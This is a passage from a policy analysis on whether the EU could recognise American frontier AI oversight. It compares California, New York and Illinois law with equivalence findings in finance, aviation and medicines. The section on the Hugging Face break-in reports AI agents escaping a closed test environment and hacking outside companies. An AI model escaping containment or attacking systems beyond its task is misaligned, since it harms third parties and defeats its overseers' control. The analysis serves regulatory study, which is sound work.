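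Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, since the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also thought that national bodies could run tests that a state "simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. He added that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies, while their Chinese competitors were unlikely to obey them.

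The point about expertise is the strongest of these. California would struggle to build a team that can judge whether a model helps with biological weapons, and it would be wasteful for every state to try. But much of California's later law requires companies to publish or report information, such as a safety framework and incident reports. A state office doesn't need access to secrets to check whether a company has published a document.

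The proposal has a more basic flaw: California would have treated a developer as compliant as soon as it signed the Code. The AI Office does not do this, so the Code would have had more legal force in California than in the EU. If the developer then broke its commitments, the AI Office could act under EU law, but California would have had no obvious basis for acting under its own.

The federal alternative was even looser, because the letter set no minimum content for a "safety-oriented agreement". A developer might have qualified by letting CAISI test its models for a few weeks, without agreeing to publish anything, report incidents or protect employees who raise concerns.

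OpenAI also had an interest in the result. According to the same letter, it had announced the week before that it intended to sign the Code and had already committed to working with CAISI. Under its own proposal, it could have met California's requirements, whatever they turned out to be, with almost no further effort. The argument about duplication could still be right, but OpenAI's interest is a good reason for an authority, rather than the developer, to decide which regimes are equivalent.

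Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. The law still lets compliance with another government's rules count, but only for incident reporting and only if those rules are in a federal document. A state office must first find the federal standard equivalent, and the developer must meet it. A testing agreement between CAISI and a single company would not qualify, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

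### An Illinois bill that named the EU

A version of OpenAI's idea reappeared in Illinois as SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. This bill is separate from SB 315, which became law in July 2026. As introduced, SB 3444 would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a transparency report.

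A developer with a substantially similar protocol could instead agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It could also sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation and letting the government release information about the results for publicly released models. A further clause accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework.

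SB 3444 comes closer to recognising foreign AI rules than any of the enacted state laws, and it shows what can go wrong without a proper finding of equivalence. The bill named the EU's requirements directly, so no Illinois agency would have compared them with the state's own or reviewed them later. To use the EU route, a developer had to agree to those requirements, but the bill did not expressly make the protection depend on following them. Claims by victims of a disaster in Illinois could have failed because the developer had made a commitment to EU regulators.

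## Does it matter that data adequacy protects a right while AI safety manages risk?

SB 3444 would have let a developer rely on EU rules that no Illinois agency had compared with the state's own. The European Commission could not recognise a country's data protection that way, because the Court of Justice would strike the decision down. One objection to using adequacy as a template is that AI law has nothing to take the Court's place. The argument has three steps:

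1. Adequacy is strict because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it to be.
2. Rules on frontier AI mostly do something else, which is to make serious harm less likely and less severe.
3. If an authority recognised a weak AI regime, a court would therefore have no right to enforce, and equivalence would be a political judgement.

The argument is accurate about data protection and fairly accurate about AI law. Its conclusion is too strong, because a legislature can set a minimum standard by statute even where the Charter does not.

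### How the Charter made adequacy strict

Lynskey and colleagues point out that the Court of Justice's early data protection rulings leaned towards the single market, which was also the legal basis of the 1995 directive. The Court's emphasis on rights grew after the Charter came into force. Safe Harbour was a finding under the same directive, so the Court derived essential equivalence by reading a twenty-year-old single-market law together with the Charter.

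A law's legal basis therefore does not settle how strictly judges will later read it. Strict review also requires someone to bring a case. The Commission kept Canada on its adequacy list despite the kind of gaps it made Japan close, and that finding will stand unless someone challenges it successfully or the Commission changes its mind.

### Is AI safety law only about risk?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its definition of systemic risk, which frontier developers must control, covers serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health, safety and security. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only deaths, injuries and property damage.

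The two laws could therefore classify the same event differently. Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that a "serious incident" under the EU Act can be an infringement of fundamental rights, which California's reporting rules do not cover. If a faulty recruitment system rejected thousands of applicants because of their ethnic origin, this could be a serious incident under the EU Act but not a critical safety incident under California's law.

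The AI Act also has two legal bases in the EU treaties, Article 114 on the internal market and Article 16 on data protection. The recitals (the Act's introductory explanations) confine Article 16, the Act's apparent link to the GDPR, to rules on three police uses of AI: identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, sorting them into categories by such data, and predicting who will commit a crime. The rules for frontier developers and the whole of the 2026 amendment rest on Article 114 alone.

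However, Article 114 does not exclude rights. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues that it now serves to build a regulated market that incorporates public interests, particularly fundamental rights. The Charter also protects life (Article 2) and physical and mental integrity (Article 3), which a bioweapon or an attack on a hospital would threaten. The European Union has already relied on the right to integrity, among other rights, to justify its 2026 ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

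Pavlidis goes further and argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds throughout the AI Act. This describes the Act's bans well, such as the one on certain kinds of social scoring. It is less convincing for the rules that require frontier developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, because nobody has a right to a model with a particular probability of misuse.

Many duties in the GDPR depend on risk. The Lyon employer must secure its payroll file in proportion to the risk, and it needs a formal impact assessment only if its use of the data is likely to create a high risk. But an employee has the same right to see her file even when the risk is low. In *Schrems*, the Court found that an interference with privacy does not require harm, whereas a badly tested AI model violates no one's right to life if it never hurts anyone.

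The two fields overlap, but data adequacy mainly protects a right, while AI safety mainly manages risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the relationship between product safety law and fundamental rights a "fundamental mismatch", because rights law is meant to give each individual the greatest possible protection through proportionality. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that a law combining the two traditions can fail if it ignores their structural differences.

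### Could a court still set a minimum?

If the Commission gained the power to recognise foreign AI oversight and used it for a country that required no model testing, an opponent could argue that the decision endangered lives in Europe. Human rights law offers some support for this argument. In 2004, in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights held that governments must regulate dangerous activities to protect life. The case concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people.

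But judges leave governments a lot of room to choose how to prevent such disasters. EU courts likewise tend to defer to EU institutions on complex technical questions and intervene only when they find a manifest error. They might annul the recognition of a country with no controls, but they would be much less likely to decide whether a country needs annual audits or which dangerous-capability tests are good enough.

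The legislature could answer such questions itself. Under the 2026 clause on products that already have their own EU safety rules, for example, the Commission may limit a duty under the AI Act only on conditions that the Act sets out. A court can check whether the Commission met those conditions without asking whether the Charter required them. Authorities in finance, aviation and medicines also judge foreign oversight of risk under statutory criteria. How political an AI finding became would depend on how precise the statute was and whether anyone could challenge the finding in court.

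### Who could sue, and over what?

Anyone whose data might be sent to the United States could complain about Safe Harbour, and one Facebook user's complaint led to its invalidation. AI safety has no such obvious claimant. If the Commission recognised a regime that was lax about biological weapons, everyone in Lyon would face roughly the same small additional danger, and no resident could point to personal data of her own that was at stake. Even in data protection, it is still unsettled whether Philippe Latombe has the right to challenge the Commission's adequacy decision directly.

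Article 89 of the AI Act gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on a general-purpose model, a right to complain about the model's developer. These companies have some interest in a safe supplier, but they also want low prices and continued access. In California, only the attorney general can sue large developers for breaking their main duties under SB 53, as Fine notes. A recognition statute would probably have to specify who may challenge a finding, for example consumer organisations or a public advocate. Otherwise, there might be no case for a court to hear.

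Protecting a right also limits how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The Court held in both *Schrems* judgments that a complete lack of legal remedies violates the essence of a right, so good data security rules could not have saved either American arrangement.

Risk is easier to trade off than a right, at least in theory. A regime that halves the probability of a disaster reduces expected deaths as much as one that halves its death toll. Yet the EU's AI legislation limits such trades. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, other product rules can replace an AI Act duty only if they protect people at least as well as that specific duty does, so an unusually strict audit could not make up for a missing test.

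This caution makes sense for frontier AI. Rapid incident reporting is useful when failures start small and developers can learn from them, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because the first incident might be catastrophic.

The assessor then has to decide what to compare. The Commission looks at both law and practice in a foreign country, but American law failed largely on its text. In AI safety, the most important results are rare, which makes them hard to compare, even though comparing results would seem more natural there. If one regime leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and another leaves 2 percent, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 percent under the first and 82 percent under the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of which regime was better.

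An assessor would therefore have to look at intermediate evidence, such as whether developers run the tests they promise and whether a bad result ever delays a release. Assessing this evidence requires expert judgement, so the assessor would have more discretion than the Commission has under Article 45. Detailed published reasons would be the main protection against misuse of that discretion, because courts would probably not redo the assessment.

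### The break-in at Hugging Face

If the Lyon employer keeps its payroll file in France, weak privacy law abroad cannot affect the file. Enforcement is often slow, but in principle stopping the transfer solves the problem. Refusing to let an AI model into the European market, however, may not remove the safety risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* noted that this became known only days before the Commission's new powers began.

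Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. These attacks came from the developers' own testing, so they did not depend on where the developers were allowed to sell.

Models can be especially risky while developers are using them internally before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request. Developers may also let these models run code on company servers or start new training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. Internal use can last for months. OpenAI staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

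### Do the rules apply before a model is on sale?

The AI Act's duties mainly apply when a company places a model on the EU market. Pistillo considers it an open question how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and to foreign systems whose output people use there, which favours coverage. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market.

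The Hugging Face attack began as a test. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial to gather data on whether a system works as intended. An escape from a closed test is hard to fit into that definition.

The Commission's guidelines help with models that eventually go on sale in Europe. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run, when it learns from huge amounts of data, and that developers must assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that later development by the same company, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. But a developer could still keep a model off the European market permanently and use it only in San Francisco.

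The table below compares how several laws treat internal use, based on the analysis by Kwon and Casper in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What the authority can learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably in part | The developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Quarterly risk summaries and incident reports |
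| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly risk summaries, incident reports and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | No enforcement before external release | Code, data and model weights, if the authority knows which company to ask |

California is more explicit than the EU in requiring large developers, under SB 53, to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the state receives only summaries and has no independent way to verify them, so it might not notice if a developer left something out.

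### What access to the European market can buy

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission's AI Office can also restrict a model's availability, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

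Before August, the Office could only ask companies for access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission pressed Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos model, and that a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once the new powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission after the July hacks. But legal powers are not much use without people to exercise them, and The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had a staff of 36.

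Recognition could add earlier supervision, which these powers lack. An authority in Brussels cannot easily inspect a training run in San Francisco, but a Californian or federal authority can if its own law allows it. The Commission could make supervision of training, testing and internal use a condition of recognising the American regime. The developer would then have a commercial reason to accept such supervision at home, and the Commission would get warnings earlier than if it waited for the model to go on sale. Recognition could therefore increase the amount of checking, although it usually reduces it.

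The threat of refusal is weaker against a developer that has few European customers or works mainly for its own government. Refusal also protects Europeans less than it does in data protection. If the Commission rejects a country's privacy law and exporters stop sending data there, the data stays safely in Europe. But a hospital in Lille is still exposed to an AI agent that escapes during a test abroad, even if the developer has left the European market because the Commission rejected its country's AI oversight. The developer would also have less reason to tell the Commission what happened.

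### Surveillance decided the data cases, but AI law exempts security

An AI assessor might never have to answer the surveillance question central to both American cases. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI contains a similar exception.

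The AI Act's national security exclusion may be broader than EU law permits. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that it conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court of Justice limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out without involving private companies. The GDPR also excludes national security, but the Court's case law keeps that exclusion narrow. If a European intelligence agency got data for an AI system from an internet provider, data protection law could still apply even though the AI Act did not.

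The exclusion also covers only systems used exclusively for security. A system that serves both an army and a police force must comply with the Act, so Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers may need separate versions. This could limit the exclusion in practice, because many useful military systems start out as commercial ones.

The AI Act's exemption for foreign police who cooperate with European authorities includes something like an adequacy test on fundamental rights, which the recitals assign to the authorities that supervise police use of AI. The Act's drafters thus kept a rights-based comparison for a foreign state's power over individuals, roughly where they also relied on the Treaty's data protection article, but created none for developers.

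The military exemption would suit a recognition procedure because the Commission could compare two countries' civilian rules without judging the Pentagon. The American complaint about European double standards would also be much weaker, because both sides would be leaving out their own armed forces.

Ignoring security law altogether would still be a mistake. A foreign government might order a developer to keep a dangerous test result secret, or to supply a model before completing the usual safety checks. If the model was also sold in Europe, the order could defeat the civilian rules the Commission had recognised. An assessor need not approve of a country's military AI, but it must know whether security agencies can override a developer's safety duties or stop the developer from reporting an incident to Brussels.

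## How do equivalence findings work in finance, aviation and medicines?

Regulators in other fields regularly judge how well another country controls a risk, though this is hard. The EU relies on foreign financial supervisors, on American certification of aircraft and on American inspections of medicine factories. These arrangements are in some ways closer to AI safety than data adequacy is, because none of them exists mainly to protect a fundamental right.

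### Finance: one country, many findings

The European Commission makes all its GDPR adequacy decisions under a single article. In finance, it had around 40 powers to recognize foreign rules as equivalent, spread over 17 EU laws, according to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). By then it had used them to make more than 280 decisions on over 30 countries. Each finding covers one activity, such as issuing credit ratings, so a country can be found equivalent for one activity but not for another.

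Some findings have modest effects, such as one on Argentina that gives EU banks more favourable capital rules for dealings with Argentine banks. A 2019 finding on Japan goes further than any adequacy decision by letting firms that enter into certain derivatives contracts with Japanese partners follow one set of collateral rules instead of two. An AI developer would want this kind of relief.

The test is whether foreign rules fully achieve the aims of the EU law, even if the rules themselves differ. Suppose the EU wants a clearing house, a company that guarantees trades between banks, to survive the failure of its two largest members. Another country could achieve this with a different mix of rules on capital and collateral.

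The Commission expects more assurance when the risk is greater, so it asks more of "high-impact" countries, whose markets EU firms use heavily, than of countries where few EU firms do business. Article 45 of the GDPR has no explicit sliding scale like this. An AI authority would probably want one, because most of the risk would come from the few countries where the leading developers work.

The Commission can also limit a finding to certain firms, products or foreign authorities, attach conditions, or set an expiry date. It may do so when a new foreign regime looks promising but has little track record, and no frontier AI law has much of one yet.

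A country has no right to a finding, even if it meets all the criteria. The Commission also considers sanctions, tax, money laundering and other foreign policy priorities, and it can withdraw a finding unilaterally. In July 2019 it repealed its findings on credit rating agencies for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. The EU had tightened its rules in 2013, and these countries decided that too little business was at stake to justify changing theirs. The Commission told them of its plans and let them respond before repealing the findings.

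A country can therefore lose recognition without changing anything at home. This could happen often in AI, where the recognising authority is likely to keep revising its own rules. The five repeals also show that the Commission will withdraw a finding when little depends on it, although it has never permanently ended one in data protection.

### The Swiss stock exchange

EU investment firms must trade certain shares on EU venues or on foreign exchanges that the Commission has found equivalent. In 2017 the Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges for only one year. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, the Commission made any extension depend on progress towards an agreement on the institutional framework for EU–Swiss relations. That agreement had little to do with how Switzerland supervised share trading.

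In December 2018 the Commission extended the finding by six months. On 18 June 2019 it judged progress on the agreement "insufficient" for another extension, and it let the finding lapse at the end of the month (Agence Europe, *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June*, 2019). SIX (2019), which runs the Swiss exchange, complained that the EU's technical authorities had judged the Swiss rules equivalent many times. SIX had an interest in the matter, but the Commission's July 2019 account doesn't mention any defect in those rules.

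From 1 July, Switzerland used a measure it had prepared in advance to prohibit EU trading venues from offering certain Swiss shares (Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). The EU's restriction did not apply to shares that rarely traded in the EU, so once EU venues stopped offering the Swiss shares, EU firms could continue to buy them in Zurich. Some of the cost of the lapse therefore fell on the EU's own trading venues.

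All this was probably lawful, given the Commission's wide discretion. But an AI developer that depended on this kind of recognition would have to follow the whole relationship between the two governments, and could lose its status over an unrelated dispute.

### London's clearing houses

A clearing house has to pay when one side of a trade defaults, so the failure of a large one could spread losses to many banks at once. After Brexit, several clearing houses that EU banks relied on were outside the EU.

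The Commission recognised the British rules for central counterparties in September 2020, but only until June 2022. It then extended the finding to June 2025, according to the law firm Macfarlanes, and in January 2025 extended it again to 30 June 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Commission Implementing Decision extends temporary equivalence of UK CCPs* (2025). EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties* explains that the Commission wanted to protect financial stability in the short term and gain time for a new law that should make the EU less dependent on London.

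Each clearing house also needs recognition from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, which sorts them into tiers by their importance to the EU's financial stability. FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs* lists LME Clear in Tier 1, and LCH and ICE Clear Europe in Tier 2, the tier for systemically important clearing houses. A Tier 1 clearing house remains mainly under its home supervisor. A Tier 2 clearing house must also meet core EU requirements, and ESMA supervises it directly, with powers to demand documents, inspect its premises and impose fines. As a last resort, the EU can require it to serve EU firms through a company authorised in the EU.

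The EU enforced its deadline for Swiss share trading but has twice postponed the one for British clearing houses, most likely because losing them would have hurt EU banks badly. Frontier AI looks more like clearing than like share trading, because many European companies build on a few foreign developers' models. Refusing recognition could therefore do too much harm within the EU to be a credible threat, but having so few developers also makes it more practical to supervise them directly.

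American financial regulators have a similar tool called substituted compliance. A European bank that trades derivatives with American clients can meet some US requirements by following European rules that the regulator has found comparable. The bank remains registered in the United States, and the American regulator can still inspect and punish it. Illinois's clause on federal AI rules also substitutes another government's rules while the state keeps the power to enforce.

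### How aviation regulators rely on each other

When Boeing designs an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design for the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must then approve it for Europe, a step called validation. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, EASA can use the FAA's work in validation, and the FAA can do the same with EASA's work when Airbus sells aircraft in the United States.

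The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* requires each side to accept the other's findings that a product meets agreed standards, so FAA engineers can check a Boeing design against a European requirement on EASA's behalf. It generally does not require either side to accept the other's standards.

EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes three routes for American approvals. Some are valid in Europe without EASA's involvement. For others, EASA issues its own approval but does no technical checks. The remaining projects get a work plan, in which the level of risk determines how much EASA examines for itself.

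The two sides tested each other before they agreed to this. The FAA audited EASA in January 2005 and returned in February 2006, according to the European Commission (2007). The American side also asked for "shadow certification projects", in which the FAA would follow EASA's work on real aircraft.

Either side can take immediate safety measures, such as grounding an aircraft, and must normally tell the other within 15 days. If consultations do not settle a disagreement, either side can stop accepting the disputed findings on 30 days' notice, or end the whole agreement on 60 days' notice. Existing approvals remain valid in both cases.

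Regulators often let a manufacturer's own engineers make some of the official findings, because those engineers know the design best. A clause that proved especially important recognised the systems for doing this that existed when the agreement took effect, and it gives these engineers' findings the same validity as the regulators' own.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and both regulators approved the first version in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down if the aircraft pitched up too steeply. MCAS measured the angle with a single sensor. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

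The FAA asked an international panel to review how it had certified the aircraft. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing. The panel did not consider delegation unsafe in itself, provided the regulator oversees the work properly. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. It may have assigned too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings on the FAA's behalf.

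During validation, EASA concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately told EASA that MCAS was new or critical, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). EASA therefore relied on a regulator that had relied on Boeing, which had underestimated the danger.

EASA still followed the FAA after the first 737 MAX crash. The FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the nose went down by itself, and EASA adopted it the same day. The aircraft kept flying for four months. Two days after the second crash, EASA suspended all 737 MAX flights in Europe, one day before the FAA grounded the aircraft.

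EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review of the 737 MAX. One of its conditions for lifting the ban was an independent examination of the design, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. EASA audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, put its own pilots in simulators, and conducted its own test flights in Vancouver.

Besides the known fault in MCAS, the review found that damage to one bundle of wires could also have pushed the nose down, which the original certification should have ruled out. Some simulator results differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned a type of precision approach for the 737 MAX in Europe because Boeing had not adequately tested it with failed sensors and EASA's own tests did not fully settle the matter.

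EASA cleared the Boeing 737 Max in January 2021. That week its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's role in projects approved by the FAA, and that EASA would now be more independent, according to AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). EASA continued to rely on the FAA to some extent, and in March 2026 it published new documents on validating low-risk products.

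More direct checking would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. During the original validation, EASA had looked at how Boeing applied the wiring rules and still missed the wiring problem. But it could discover its mistake later because it had its own engineers and test pilots and could examine Boeing's work. An AI authority that relied entirely on a foreign regulator might have nobody left who could find such a mistake.

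### Medicines: watching the inspectors at work

A medicine factory must follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on matters such as cleanliness, testing and record-keeping. American and EU inspectors used to visit many of the same factories. Under the current agreement they rely on each other's visits instead, but each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine.

The assessments came first. From May 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed audits in which inspectors from two European countries examined a third country's inspectorate. They started in Sweden, where the auditors came from the UK and Norway, and had observed 13 more audits by March 2017, according to RAPS (2017), an association of regulatory professionals. The FDA could therefore see how European inspectors were assessed, which it could not have learned from European legislation.

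USTR's *United States–European Union Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices* requires an "equivalence assessment" by the EU and a "capability assessment" by the United States. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at an equivalent level, European Pharmaceutical Review reports. Reliance began that November.

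Assessing the EU was hard because each of its 28 member states had its own authority. They shared the same EU rules, but the FDA did not assume that they all inspected equally well, so it assessed them country by country, which took five years. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that Slovakia was the last to pass, on 11 July 2019. The FDA could rely on each authority as soon as that authority passed, without waiting for the others.

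The arrangement expanded to veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the EU's authorities for these products in May 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA: Revised Q&A MRA EU-USA*. Since October 2025, following a pilot programme, EU regulators may also rely on FDA inspections of factories outside the United States, according to GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026). Both sides can still inspect in each other's territory at any time in exceptional cases, according to the European Medicines Agency.

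If the EU wanted to rely on American AI oversight, it would have to assess each state's authority separately, as the FDA did with the medicines inspectorates of EU member states. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws but separate authorities, so a good report on one would be little evidence of the others' competence.

| | Data adequacy | Finance | Aviation | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
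| What the assessor examines | A country's privacy law, supervision and government access to data | Rules and supervision for one financial activity | Another regulator's system for certifying products | Each authority that inspects factories |
| Test | Essential equivalence | The same outcomes, with more assurance where the risk is higher | Systems "sufficiently compatible" to accept findings | Ability to inspect at an equivalent level |
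| Main evidence | Legal texts and official explanations | Legal analysis, talks and monitoring | Audits and shadowed projects | Observed audits |
| How reliance ends | The Commission repeals the decision, it expires or a court annuls it | The Commission withdraws the finding or lets it expire | Suspension after 30 days or termination after 60 | A reassessment can lead to loss of recognition |
| Right to inspect abroad | None from the finding itself | Usually left to the home supervisor, except for firms such as Tier 2 clearing houses | Each regulator helps the other gain access | Either side, in exceptional cases |

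### Standards, accidents and inspectors

Finance, aviation and medicines all had detailed standards before their regulators began to rely on each other. Financial regulators draw on international rules from bodies such as the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, although the European Commission does not automatically treat a country that follows them as equivalent. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice for AI dates only from July 2025, and regulators have little experience of which AI tests predict real harm.

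Even mature standards can fall behind the technology. Some of the requirements for the 737 MAX dated from 1967, when regulators first certified the 737. The review panel warned that as systems become more complex and interact in unexpected ways, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. A frontier AI model is at least as likely to be unsafe despite complying, because its developers often discover its abilities only after training it.

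Aviation also has a great deal of experience to learn from. The panel cited one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Investigators can recover flight recorders, and EASA grounded the 737 MAX because the evidence from two crashes looked similar. By contrast, California's duty to report critical AI incidents has applied only since January 2026. The Hugging Face break-in produced detailed reports, but a single case cannot show which country's oversight works better.

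Finally, a regulator needs qualified staff to judge a foreign regulator's work. The FDA could send experienced factory inspectors to watch European audits, but the FAA lacked enough specialists for the 737 MAX even after decades of certifying aircraft. The Commission's small AI unit could learn a lot by observing a foreign authority's evaluations, as the FDA did, but only if that authority carries out its own evaluations rather than just reading the developer's reports.

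## What would a comparison of two frontier AI regimes look at?

An assessor comparing two countries' oversight of frontier AI could start from the criteria for data adequacy, which cover the content of the rules, their enforcement and the government's power to override them. Applied to AI developers, these criteria become five questions:

1. Which models and developers do the rules cover?
2. What must developers do, both before release and while they use a model internally?
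3. Who checks the developer's work?
4. What powers does the regulator have, and how independent is it?
5. What happens after an incident, and would a foreign authority hear about it?

The right to see and correct one's own data has no real counterpart in frontier AI regimes, but government override does. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A defence contract that required a developer to keep a test result secret could therefore override part of the state's law. An assessor would want to know whether such contracts exist, which may be hard to find out.

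### The EU and three American states

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six are state bills, including some that never became law. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover.

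CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the bill sets a 72-hour deadline. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), published after the governor signed the bill, also gives 72 hours. The American columns below therefore follow the legislation: AGORA's copy for California, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the engrossed (pre-signature) version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European deadlines come from CSIS's summary of the Code.

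| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, or designation by the AI Office | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Annual revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Evaluating the model | Required | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides, from 2028 |
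| Outside check | Under the Code, external evaluators, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Optional, but the developer must disclose it | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline in CSIS's summary | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
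| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Power to restrict a model | Yes | None in the Act | No operation without a filed disclosure statement | No operation without a filed disclosure statement |

The AI Act and the state laws use similar terms for evaluation, but their requirements differ more than those terms suggest. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. California and New York require a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to follow that framework, but the developer chooses its own thresholds. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires it to describe how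 the company "approaches" each one, so New York would probably have the stronger case against a vague framework.

The two regimes also use different kinds of outside checks. The Illinois auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever the result. But the audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, so the auditor does not have to test the model. The Code's external evaluators test the model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. CSIS discusses both checks under third-party evaluation. An assessor who treated them as the same could miss that an Illinois auditor might approve a company that has excellent procedures but a dangerous model.

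The EU is badly placed to demand much independence from foreign regulators, because its own AI Office is part of the Commission. New York's new office reports to the state's financial services superintendent. Neither office has the independence that EU law requires of a data protection authority. Only the states' attorneys general can sue for the penalties, and they are somewhat independent of the governors because voters elect them separately. New York also charges large developers for the cost of its office, which should make it easier to hire people who understand the models.

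The penalties differ greatly. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company hundreds of millions. New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but New York's statement is a registration requirement covering owners, addresses and contacts, so a company could meet it in full while operating an unsafe model.

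### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose the San Francisco developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Lyon and Chicago. This is five times the EU's threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The model is at half the threshold in all three states, so none of their frontier model duties applies to it, however rich the company is.

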